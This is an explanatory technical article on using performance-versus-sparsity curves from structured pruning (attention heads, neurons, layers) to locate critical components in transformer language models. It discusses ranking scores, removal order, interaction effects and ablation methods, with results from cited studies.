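# Performance-versus-sparsity curves for finding critical components in pruned language models

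## What structured pruning removes and what the curve shows

Structured pruning removes whole components from a trained neural network. In a language model, these are usually attention heads, feed-forward neurons, or entire layers. Engineers prune models to make them smaller and faster, and researchers also do it to find out what a model depends on. They remove components a few at a time, measure some ability after each removal, and plot the score against the sparsity, which is the fraction removed. This performance-versus-sparsity curve often stays flat for a while and then drops steeply, which suggests that the latest removals included something the model needed.

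The method predates today's language models. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) drew "cumulative ablation curves" for image classifiers by switching off more and more units in random order until accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained on scrambled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. So the shape of the curve reflected how a network classified images as well as how much spare capacity it had.

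### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but layers communicate only through it. Each component reads from the stream through one set of weights and adds its result back through another.

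Each layer has an attention half and a feed-forward half. The attention half contains several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. At a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The feed-forward half consists of neurons and works on each token separately. A neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern in the stream and produce a number, a fixed non-linear function transforms that number, and the neuron adds its outgoing weights, scaled by the result, to the stream.

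GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still popular for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives GPT-2 small 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in total.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Everything in the stream arrived by addition, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the whole prediction as a sum with a term for each component (setting aside a rescaling step):

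next-token scores = (embedding + all head outputs + all neuron outputs) × output matrix

Removing a head from layer 3 changes the input to every component from that layer's feed-forward half onwards, so their outputs may change too. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses this kind of removal to study specialist vocabulary, explains that removing a component eliminates both its direct contribution and its effect on all later layers. Most of the difficulty in interpreting performance-versus-sparsity curves comes from these indirect effects.

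### Whole units or single weights

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights that seem dispensable, leaving zeros scattered through the matrices. It can remove a very large share of the weights with little damage. Structured pruning is coarser because it removes whole components, such as attention heads or neurons, but it leaves smaller matrices that are still dense. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) gives this as the practical advantage of structured pruning, because ordinary accelerator chips handle dense matrices efficiently. Structured pruning also helps with diagnosis, because a head or a neuron has an input and an output, so it makes sense to ask what it contributes. It's much harder to say what one of GPT-2 small's 117 million weights is for.

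Removing a unit means removing all its weights. For an attention head, *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the query, key and value weights that feed it and the block of the output matrix that carries its result into the residual stream. For a neuron in the gated feed-forward layers of newer models, it lists the matching "up" and "gate" weights on the way in and the neuron's outgoing row. Deleting these weights saves memory and time, but a diagnostic test can instead multiply the unit's output by zero while the model runs. This gives the same predictions as deletion and can be undone by changing the multiplier back to one. Researchers call this masking, or zero ablation.

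People who prune a model to compress it want the curve to stay flat for as long as possible, and they often retrain the pruned model lightly to recover lost performance. Retraining can rebuild a lost ability from other parts of the model, so people who want to know which abilities the model loses as performance falls leave the remaining weights alone.

The two jobs also need different scores. Compression work leans on benchmark accuracy and on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, show how that can mislead. They pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and tested it on sentences where Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the right continuation is "Mary". The intact model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. With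 30% of its neurons gone, selected by the size of their weights, it did so 17.7% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. With a random 30% of heads gone the figure was 36.4%. Perplexity on simple stories ranked the two models the other way round, at 74.6 for the missing neurons and 140.1 for the missing heads. (The intact model scored 11.5, so nobody would mistake either for healthy. But anyone using perplexity to decide which model had kept more of the name-choosing ability would pick the wrong one.)

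### The score as a function of what is missing

A little notation makes it clear what a curve measures. Let S be the set of components removed so far, and let f(S) be the model's score without them, on a fixed test where higher is better. The intact model scores f(∅). To draw a curve, put all N components in some order c₁, c₂, …, c_N, remove them in turn, and plot f(S_k) against k/N, where S_k contains the first k components. The marginal effect of a component c is the further loss from removing it once S has already gone:

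Δ(c | S) = f(S) − f(S ∪ {c})

It is positive when the removal hurts and negative when the model does better without the component. Each downward step of the curve is one of these marginal effects, and they add up exactly:

f(∅) − f(S_k) = Δ(c₁ | ∅) + Δ(c₂ | S₁) + … + Δ(c_k | S_{k−1})

Removing the same components in a different order gives a curve with the same starting and final scores. The order only changes how the total loss is divided among the steps. If a step removes several components at once, the change in score is their joint effect, and the curve doesn't show how much each one contributed.

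The "given S" part can change the answer a lot. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. It tests copying by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and scores how much better the model predicts the repeat than the original. Wang removed heads by freezing their outputs at an average value instead of zero. Removing only head 11 in layer 4 destroyed 1.9% of the copying ability. Removing 24 other heads, which an analysis of the model's weights had put in the same cluster, destroyed 13.5%, less than the 36.1% destroyed by removing one random set of the same size. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%.

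| Order of removal | Loss at first step | Loss at second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 11 of layer 4, then the 24 others | 1.9 points | 71.0 points | 72.9% |
| The 24 others, then head 11 of layer 4 | 13.5 points | 59.4 points | 72.9% |

So removing the same head lowers performance by about 2 points or about 59, depending on what was removed before it. The head looks unimportant when it is removed first, but like the most important head in the model when it is removed last. Both numbers are correct. The smaller one measures the effect of removing the head from the full model, and the larger one measures the effect of removing it after all the other removals.

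The dependence can also run in the other direction. The same cluster contains five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Removing them alone eliminates 60.8% of the ability, but removing them after the other 25 eliminates only another 21.8 percentage points, for a total loss of 94.7%, because most of the copying had already stopped.

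In larger models, too, the set of heads that appears important can vary between runs. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted an adjustable gate to every head in several Llama 3 models, repeating the fit from ten random starting points. On a syntax test with the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads were helpful in at least one run, but only 1.4% were helpful in all ten. The results were more consistent for mathematics, where 25.3% of heads were helpful in every run. They conclude that a model contains several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role in the task depends on which other heads are active.

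One response is to average over removal orders. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) scores each head by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that here is the head's mean marginal effect over all possible orders. A negative value means that switching the head on hurts performance. Computing the value exactly requires testing every subset of heads, and 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so the paper estimates it from random orders. A curve that removes the 144 heads one by one tests only 145 of those subsets, all from a single order. One head in the paper's multilingual model helped with Swahili and hurt with all 14 other languages tested, so a head's marginal effect also depends on the test. Averaging is fairer than relying on a single order, but a mean can't show that a head matters only when certain others are missing.

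### The 2019 head-pruning experiments

The experiment that brought these curves to transformers is Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They used two models. One translated English into French, with an encoder that processes the English sentence and a decoder that produces the French one. The other was BERT, Google's text-analysis model, tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They put a switch ξ_h in front of every head, so that an attention layer's output became

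ξ₁ · head₁ + ξ₂ · head₂ + … + ξ_H · head_H

with each ξ_h equal to 1 or 0, and they left the trained weights untouched.

They began by masking one head at a time. The translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Removing a single head changed that score significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and half of those 8 changes were improvements. The largest loss was about half a point. (At their 1% significance level, 96 tests should produce roughly one false positive, so the true count could be slightly lower.) They described most heads as "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualifier matters because they had measured Δ(h | ∅) for each head, in the notation above, and found it close to zero. Those results don't show what would happen if fifty heads were removed together.

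A harsher test kept only the best head in a layer and masked the rest. Performance also held up for most layers in this test, and no layer in BERT showed a significant loss. But in the translation model, doing this to the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, where the decoder attends to the English sentence, lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads in each model with a gradient-based importance score and removed them in steps of 10%, least important first. The translation model's performance barely changed until about 20% of its heads were gone, and BERT's barely changed until about 40%. After that, both scores fell sharply. On three further tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads before its performance dropped much, so the number of heads that can be removed depends on the task as well as the model. Attention made up only about a third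 of the parameters in either model, so removing half the heads removes roughly a sixth of the parameters.

Pruning each kind of attention separately gave different curves. The model still produced reasonable translations, at around 30 BLEU, with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention. Pruning encoder-decoder attention did serious harm much earlier, and translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of those heads were removed. This fits the architecture, since the English sentence reaches the French output only through encoder-decoder attention. A single curve over all the heads would have mixed these effects.

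The last experiment plotted a curve at each stage of training for a smaller German-to-English model. After the first and second passes through the data, the score fell in a straight line as heads were removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, the curve had a flat stretch, where removing up to 40% of heads left 85–90% of the score. The flat stretch therefore develops during training, as some heads become important and others contribute little, rather than being built into the architecture.

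Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reached a similar result at the same time by another method. Removing 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian translation model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with recognisable specialised roles were the last to be removed. Neither study used a GPT-style model, which has no separate encoder and therefore no encoder-decoder attention. As late as 2025, Nam and colleagues described the head-pruning literature on modern GPT-style models as limited. Later work has found the same general shape, but the 20% and 40% figures shouldn't be applied to a current model.

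### What a sharp drop suggests

A sharp drop can be explained in at least three ways. The most obvious is that the last removal took out something important. The component may instead have been one of several substitutes, as in Wang's copying example, and become important only when the others had gone. Or the ranking may have been wrong, placing a component that had always mattered too low in the order. In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) argue for this third explanation in BERT. Among the heads removed during the drop, they found some with low importance scores that attended strongly to the words that decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. However, they illustrate this with only one misclassified sentence, and strong attention to a word doesn't prove that the model needed the head.

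None of the three readings identifies which component caused the drop. In Michel and colleagues' curves, a 10% step removed about 14 heads in BERT and about 29 in the translation model. The drop narrows the search to the batch removed at that step, or to that batch combined with everything removed before it.

It's also unclear which ability was lost. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, counted how many passages of training text GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, could reproduce word for word. They removed 729 of its 1,200 heads, chosen to preserve its predictions of Wikipedia text. The count fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random lowered the count further, to 330, but perplexity rose to 146.82, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary text properly. The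 memorisation count alone doesn't show whether a model has lost memorised passages specifically or the ability to predict text in general.

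## Choosing the components, the order and the means of removal

Anyone who draws a performance-versus-sparsity curve has to decide what counts as one component, which components to remove first, and what replaces a removed component's output. Each choice can change where performance drops on the curve, and a bad choice can cause a drop that has little to do with the ability being studied.

### What counts as one component

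"10% sparsity" means little until somebody says 10% of what. In GPT-2 small, a head has four blocks of 768 × 64 weights, which makes 196,608 weights in total. A neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,536. One head is therefore as large as 128 neurons. Removing 10% of the heads takes away a little over 2% of the model's parameters, while removing 10% of the neurons takes away nearly 5%. (About a third of the parameters are embeddings, which neither kind of pruning touches.)

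Published sparsity figures use different denominators. In *CFSP*, a method for compressing language models, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measure sparsity as the share of feed-forward neurons removed. Their "50%" version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 keeps 5.21 billion of 8.03 billion parameters, so it has lost 35%. A single layer can also have several sparsities, depending on what is counted. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 that a number-comparison task needs. In the first layer it kept 3 of 12 heads but only 144 of the 768 dimensions that make up the heads' outputs, so the attention half was 75% sparse counted by heads and 81% counted by dimensions.

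The label may also be rounded. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics and code. They kept the number of surviving neurons in each layer divisible by 128, because graphics chips multiply matrices of those sizes faster. Their "5%" was 5.41% in the 7-billion-parameter models and 5.71% in the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. The difference hardly matters where a curve is flat, but the exact values are worth plotting where it is steep.

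Heads are harder to count in newer models. A head's query weights determine what it looks for, its key weights determine what each token offers as a match, and its value weights determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. *QK-Wanda* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1-8B, where each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so every four query heads share a pair. Deleting a key weight therefore changes four heads, while deleting a query weight changes only one.

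Pruning methods handle query heads that share a key-value head in two ways. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) treats a key-value head and all its query heads as one unit. *EfficientLLM* (2025) allows query heads to be removed separately and keeps the shared keys and values until the last query head in the group is removed. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026) follows the same rule and splits the score of the shared weights evenly among the group's query heads so that those weights aren't counted several times.

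The choice between single query heads and whole groups affects the sparsity values on the horizontal axis. A group in Llama 3.1-8B has ten equal-sized blocks of weights: four for queries, four for outputs, one for keys and one for values. Removing three of the four query heads removes six blocks, and removing the fourth removes the other four, because no remaining head uses the keys and values. Single query heads are usually better for locating an ability because each one's output can be switched off separately, while whole groups make sense for saving memory.

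Mixture-of-experts models split each feed-forward layer into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, prune single neurons inside the experts and leave attention alone, so their 20% refers only to expert neurons. They found that their method pruned rarely used experts the most. That's sensible for compression, but it could mislead a diagnostic test, because an expert that handles, say, Swahili grammar will look useless if the router sends it few tokens from the text used for ranking.

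A whole layer is the coarsest choice. A 32-layer model gives a curve with only 32 steps of about 3% each, and every step removes both heads and neurons.

### Why attention and feed-forward layers need separate curves

Before settling on their method, Wang and colleagues pruned the attention and feed-forward parts of LLaMA2-7B separately and measured perplexity. Perplexity got much worse with attention at only 10% sparsity, but stayed more stable with the feed-forward layers even at 50%. The difference is greater when measured in parameters, since 10% of attention is about 3% of the model's parameters and half the feed-forward width is about 32%.

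The feed-forward layers were more stable only in comparison with attention. When Wang and colleagues used their own ranking to remove half the feed-forward neurons from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 67.98 to 41.67, and perplexity rose from 6.82 to 17.45.

Huang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view of attention. They attached an adjustable gate to every head and neuron, froze the original weights, and trained the gates to preserve the model's predictions within a sparsity budget. The share of heads they could remove varied more from layer to layer than the share of neurons, which they take as a sign that attention is the more redundant part. But redundancy in attention could vary more between layers without being greater overall, so the two findings may be compatible. The methods also differ, since Huang and colleagues chose components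 together rather than by a fixed score, and the surviving gates could settle above or below one, so the remaining components could partly make up for the missing ones.

The safest conclusion is that tolerance for pruning is specific to the type of component and the pruning method, so each type needs its own curve. If one curve covers both heads and neurons, a drop in performance may only mark the point where pruning reached the heads in the ranking.

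### Scores for ranking components

Testing every possible set of components is out of the question, so researchers give each component a score and remove them in that order. The simplest score adds up the sizes of a component's weights:

M_c = Σ |w|, over all weights w in component c

Ranking components by weight size needs no data and takes seconds, but it's a poor guide to importance because small weights can carry large and important inputs. Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B by weight size, and the benchmark average fell from 67.98 to 29.26. Removing the same share by their own score, which also accounts for how active each neuron is, left the average at 58.61. Removing 50% by weight size gave 29.06, so the average had already reached its floor at 20%.

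Most of the difference between the better method and the weight-size version must come from the ranking. The weight-size version removed the same share from every layer and the better method didn't, but Wang and colleagues also tried their own score with equal shares. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with a chance score of about 25, that version got 50.91 and the weight-size ranking got 23.71.

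A better-founded score asks how fast the model's error changes when a component is turned down slightly. Michel and colleagues used this one to produce their curves. With ξ_h as the switch on head h and L as the model's loss (its prediction error), the score is

I_h = E |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where E is the average over a set of example texts. Since ξ_h multiplies the head's output, the chain rule turns this into

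I_h = E |Att_h(x) · ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|

where Att_h(x) is the head's output on text x. A head scores highly if it produces a large output in a direction that the loss is sensitive to. One forward pass and one backward pass per example give the scores of all heads at once. Yu, An and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, apply the same idea to neurons, multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it.

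Without the absolute value, a head that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half would average out at zero. But taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the effect, so a head that makes the model worse can rank as highly as one that makes it better. Another weakness is that the score measures the slope at ξ_h = 1 and assumes that the slope stays the same down to 0. Even so, Michel and colleagues got better curves from this score than from ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

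They also rescaled the scores within each layer, dividing by the length of that layer's vector of scores. A head near the top of the ranking is therefore important relative to the other heads in its layer, but not necessarily relative to every head in the model.

Neither score distinguishes a component that serves the target task from one that serves everything. Siam and colleagues tried to separate the two with a selectivity score:

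S_n = (μ_target − μ_distractor) / (σ_n + ε)

Here μ_target is neuron n's average activation on target prompts, μ_distractor is its average on unrelated prompts, and σ_n is its standard deviation across all prompts. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. For the mathematics models, the target prompts were 800 school-level word problems, and the distractors were reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversations. A neuron's activation on a prompt is the average of its absolute values over the prompt's tokens, so the score reflects how active the neuron is, regardless of sign.

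A neuron with a positive score is more active on mathematics but isn't necessarily useful for it. Siam and colleagues point out this problem. A neuron with average activations of 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 on the distractors gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4 if their standard deviations match, because both differences are −0.3. Yet the first neuron is five times as active on the target task. Removing neurons with low selectivity therefore removes some that do general work, on which mathematics also depends.

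Every score here except weight size depends on the example text. Yu and colleagues argue that the usual small sample, such as 128 Wikipedia passages, causes pruning methods to misjudge neurons and pruned models to lose abilities on other tasks. For a diagnostic curve, the ranking text should include the target task, but the prompts used for ranking should differ from those used to measure performance. Siam and colleagues kept the two sets separate.

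### Which end of the ranking goes first

Removing the least important components first shows how much the model can do without. This is the standard order for compression, but it is less suited to finding critical components because the model usually fails long before the removals reach the top of the ranking. BERT's performance began to fall after about 40% of its heads had been removed, so the heads removed during the drop were ones the score had ranked near the middle, and the top-ranked heads were still in place.

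Removing the most important first tests the ranking directly. If the score has found components that matter, performance should fall almost at once. Siam and colleagues ran both orders. When they removed the neurons most selective for the target task, their models were close to failure at about 5% and had collapsed by about 10%, with incoherent output. In the opposite order, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model went from 94.47% correct to 92.19% at 10% and still managed 57.85% at 35%. (The smallest code model was more fragile and fell from 62.80% to 47.56% at the first 5% step, even with the supposedly dispensable neurons going first.)

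The order of removal also changes the marginal effect being measured. Removing the most important components first leaves nearly all the others in place, so substitutes can partly compensate for each loss, an effect called self-repair. When the least important are removed first, many possible substitutes for an important component are already gone by the time it is removed. Removing the copying head in GPT-2 small caused a loss of 2 points or 59, depending on when it was removed, so the head would look minor on one curve and decisive on the other. A component whose removal causes a large loss in both orders is a much stronger candidate than one whose removal does so in only one.

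Removing components in random order shows how much performance drops without any selection, and the other two curves are hard to interpret without this baseline. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) switched off 30% of the neurons in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity was 288 when the least important neurons went first under the best ranking, and averaged about 548,000 over three random selections.

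### Equal shares or one ranking for the whole model

Given a ranking, one can remove the same share from every layer or apply one cut-off to the whole model. Removing equal shares is simple and avoids emptying any layer, but it also forces bad choices. Siam and colleagues found that neurons in the early layers mostly favoured the distractor tasks, while those in the middle layers tended to favour the target task. They still removed the same share from every layer, so they had to remove some neurons with positive selectivity.

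Letting the shares vary usually preserves more performance. Wang and colleagues set each layer's budget by how far the layer rotates the vectors passing through it. At 20% sparsity, this raised Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 50.91 to 56.43, although perplexity barely changed, from 9.08 to 8.97. Yu and colleagues use a similar measure but keep each layer between 0.5 and 1.5 times the overall target. Huang and colleagues found that switching from a global budget to equal shares per layer lowered LLaMA-7B's average accuracy by only 0.48 points. For DeepSeekMoE-16B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same switch lowered it by 1.09 points, and using equal shares within every expert lowered it by 1.97.

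A global ranking is better for compression, but it makes a drop in performance harder to interpret. It might remove nearly every head in one layer by 30% sparsity. If performance then falls, the cause could be the loss of the last few heads removed, or it could be that the layer has stopped moving information at all. Recording how many components remain in each layer at every step takes little effort and makes this case easy to spot. A global ranking also needs scores that are comparable between layers, which is why they are rescaled.

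### Why a good ranking can still pick a bad set

Ye and Zhang (2026) prove in *PruneShift* that a strong correlation with the real effect of removal isn't enough to justify a score, though people often defend scores this way. Their argument concerns whole sets of components, because each point on a curve corresponds to one particular set.

Suppose there are ten candidate sets of heads, all the same size. Removing the best set doesn't lower performance, removing the second-best lowers it by 40 points, and removing any of the other eight lowers it by more than 40. A score that ranks the sets correctly except for swapping the top two would pick the second-best set, so performance would fall by 40 points when the drop could have been avoided.

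Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, hardly registers the mistake. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and N is the number of items. Two sets have each moved by one place, so Σd² = 2. With N = 10,

ρ = 1 − 12/990 ≈ 0.988

which most people would call excellent. With 100 candidates and the same swap, it would be 0.99999. The 40 points could just as well be 4 or 400, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gap. Kendall correlation, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, is 0.956 for ten candidates and also approaches 1 as their number grows.

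The proof shows only that this can happen, so Ye and Zhang tested real rankings, with mixed results. They used various scores to pick sets of components in BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on one question-answering dataset, then compared those sets with fixed alternatives on a new dataset of textbook questions. The score's choice did better in 7 of 20 comparisons, the alternative did better in 6, and the other 7 were too close to call. In another test, they measured 128 candidate sets directly instead of using scores, and picked the best. On fresh questions, that choice clearly beat a fixed alternative in only one of four settings.

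Ye and Zhang also tested a possible cause. Researchers usually check a score on randomly sampled sets, but a pruning method searches for sets with unusually good scores, where the errors may be different. They varied how much weight the check gave to the sets competing to be chosen. Less weight led to larger errors and worse choices in all 16 comparisons planned in advance. Across the experiment, the set chosen by score was truly the best in 18.1% of trials.

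Ye and Zhang's last experiment used OSSCAR, an existing pruning method, on the small language model OPT-125M. The method's internal estimates were more accurate near its chosen sets than elsewhere in 68 of 75 comparisons. But when they compared the chosen sets with fixed alternatives on new text, OSSCAR lost one of 25 comparisons and the other 24 were inconclusive.

One reason why scores fail is that they treat components separately. Ye and Zhang measure the interaction between components i and j as

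q_ij = L_ij − L_i − L_j + L_0

where L_0 is the intact model's loss, L_i and L_j are the losses without one of them, and L_ij is the loss without both. If the effects simply add up, q_ij is zero. In the GPT-2 copying experiment, treating the 24 other heads as one unit and measuring loss in percentage points of copying ability, the interaction is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = 57.5 points. No score based on removing them separately could have predicted most of the damage.

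When drawing a curve, it helps to test the set of heads selected by the ranking, not just their scores. Comparing this set with a few others of the same size at the step where performance drops will show whether the selection was good. This comparison is more informative than any correlation over all the heads.

### Important heads that a model can lose

A different kind of evidence seems to cast doubt on the whole approach. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed heads from an English-Russian translation model that had 144 of them and scored 29.09 BLEU when intact. Earlier work had found that the important heads tended to be in the lower self-attention layers and the higher encoder-decoder attention layers. Budhraja and colleagues removed the same number of heads in two ways, mostly sparing those layers or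 mostly targeting them.

| Heads removed | Important layers mostly spared | Important layers mostly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

How the heads were chosen made almost no difference. Even random removal was nearly harmless. Removing 75% of the heads lowered BLEU by less than one point, and removing half of BERT's heads lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average across four tasks. In BERT, though, sparing the attention in the middle layers and not removing it from neighbouring layers together did help. Removing attention from the middle layers did more harm than removing it from the same number of top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons. Removing it from the six odd-numbered layers did less harm on all four tasks than removing it from the top six or the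 bottom six, although removing it from the even-numbered layers gave mixed results.

Budhraja and colleagues retrained the models after removing attention heads, for 30 passes through the data in the translation model and 10 in BERT. With one head left in every attention layer, their English-Russian model lost 1.62 BLEU points. Michel and colleagues didn't retrain, and their model lost 13.56 points when they left one head in just a single layer. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but retraining probably explains most of the gap.

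*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes heads that are important when all the others stay fixed from heads that are important when the others can adapt to their absence. A head can easily be one and not the other. After enough retraining, the surviving heads may no longer correspond to the originals at all. Budhraja and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to manage without its important heads, but little evidence about whether the trained model was using them. The result also concerns heads classed as important by their location, and a layer known for important heads will contain some unimportant ones.

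So a curve drawn without retraining can't show, on its own, that a component is indispensable.

### Deleting, zeroing, averaging and borrowing

Compression software deletes a component by removing its rows and columns from the weight matrices, and masking is exactly equivalent to this. But many compression methods also adjust the remaining weights to make up for the loss, so their curves measure the combined effect of the removal and the adjustment. Yu and colleagues describe this adjustment, which they call "numerical compensation", as a usual part of pruning without retraining, and OSSCAR also recalculates the remaining weights.

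*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there's no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, and the component's output may never have been zero during training. Suppose that a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, plus a smaller part that varies and carries the information. Later layers were trained with the constant vector always present. Zeroing the head removes both parts, so every later layer receives an input unlike anything from training. Some of the resulting damage is therefore unrelated to the information the head was supplying.

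Mean ablation keeps the constant. It replaces a component's activation a(x) on the current input with its average over a reference set D:

a(x) → E_{d∼D}[a(d)]

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies within D, the data used to compute the average, so a full description of the experiment has to specify D. Averaging over prompts that all ask for a name preserves the signal that a name should come next. Averaging over general web text mostly doesn't, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* suggested that it should then behave much like zero ablation, which the post's authors agreed with. It also matters whether the average is computed separately for each position in the prompt or over all positions together. The average can also be an unusual value. For example, a neuron that is either off or strongly on may never be halfway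 in normal use.

Resampling, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. The model really does produce this value, although it may not fit with the surrounding activations. Resampling removes the component's original information but also adds information from the other input, which can distort the output.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both zeroing components and adding random noise to the input embeddings can push a model far outside its usual states. They regard averages and resampling as more principled because these keep activations closer to normal. Their main finding is that the choice of method greatly affects the result.

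They re-examined the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a set of heads that earlier researchers had identified as choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. To test a circuit, one disables everything outside it and sees how much of the behaviour survives:

recovered = (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong) × 100%

The score is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one with only the circuit working, as a percentage of the intact model's preference. The original researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, and the circuit scored 87%. Miller and colleagues changed one detail at a time. Scores were lower when they resampled outputs from the three-name sentences instead of averaging them, and when they disabled the other heads at every position instead of only at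 those the circuit specified. Cutting individual connections between components, instead of replacing a component's whole output, pushed the typical score well above 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name. All of these tests were on the same circuit in the same model.

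Averaging the score differences over all prompts and then taking the percentage gave a lower result than taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging the percentages.

Another of their cases shows that a curve's floor can depend on how components are removed. Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, was tested on whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When averages replaced all of its activations, it was right about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport replaced them instead, a method called resampling, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations pointed to the wrong answer. Anyone who defines "ability destroyed" as falling to chance would misread the resampling result.

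Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program instead of training, so its workings are known exactly. It reads a string of letters and reports the share that are "x" so far. One of its attention heads uses its direct connection to the input only to get each letter's position. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing that signal with the one from another string (resampling) changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing the signal removes the positions and shows that the connection is essential. Both results are correct, because zeroing identifies the parts the model needs to do the task from scratch, while resampling identifies the parts that carry what differs between strings.

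Later experiments on larger models have also found that results depend on the means of removal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed connections outside its circuits in models of up to about a billion parameters. When it replaced the connections with averages, the circuits kept an accuracy of 14–68%, but when it replaced them with zeros, the larger models fell to 0.5% or less. The same larger models kept 35–90% when it zeroed whole components instead of connections. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also treats zeroing heads as a harsher test than averaging, and the results from zeroing varied more.

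However, replacing activations with averages doesn't always do less damage than replacing them with activations from other inputs. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for completing code documentation by resampling and then tested them with averages. Two of them, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper also reports a pattern consistent with results becoming more sensitive to the replacement method as more connections are removed. The replaced share rises from left to right along a sparsity curve, so the choice of replacement may barely affect the result at 5% but determine it at 40%.

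The values used to replace a removed head's output can change the ranking. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main name-choosing heads are missing. It ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone and scored the rankings on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeroing gave 0.603, resampling 0.691, random values with the same average and spread 0.699, and averaging 0.753. A ranking that accounted for heads already removed scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. At least for this task, accounting for earlier removals mattered more than the choice of replacement.

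The choice of replacement depends on the claim. Zeroing is the right way to test whether a pruned model will work, because it gives the same predictions as real deletion. Averages over a task's prompts are usually better for finding the components that carry information for that task, because they leave general processing intact. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) preferred averages to patching because patching made good scores easier to get but produced less complete circuits. The ranking, the main curve and the random baseline should all use the same replacement, or the differences between them will partly reflect the method.

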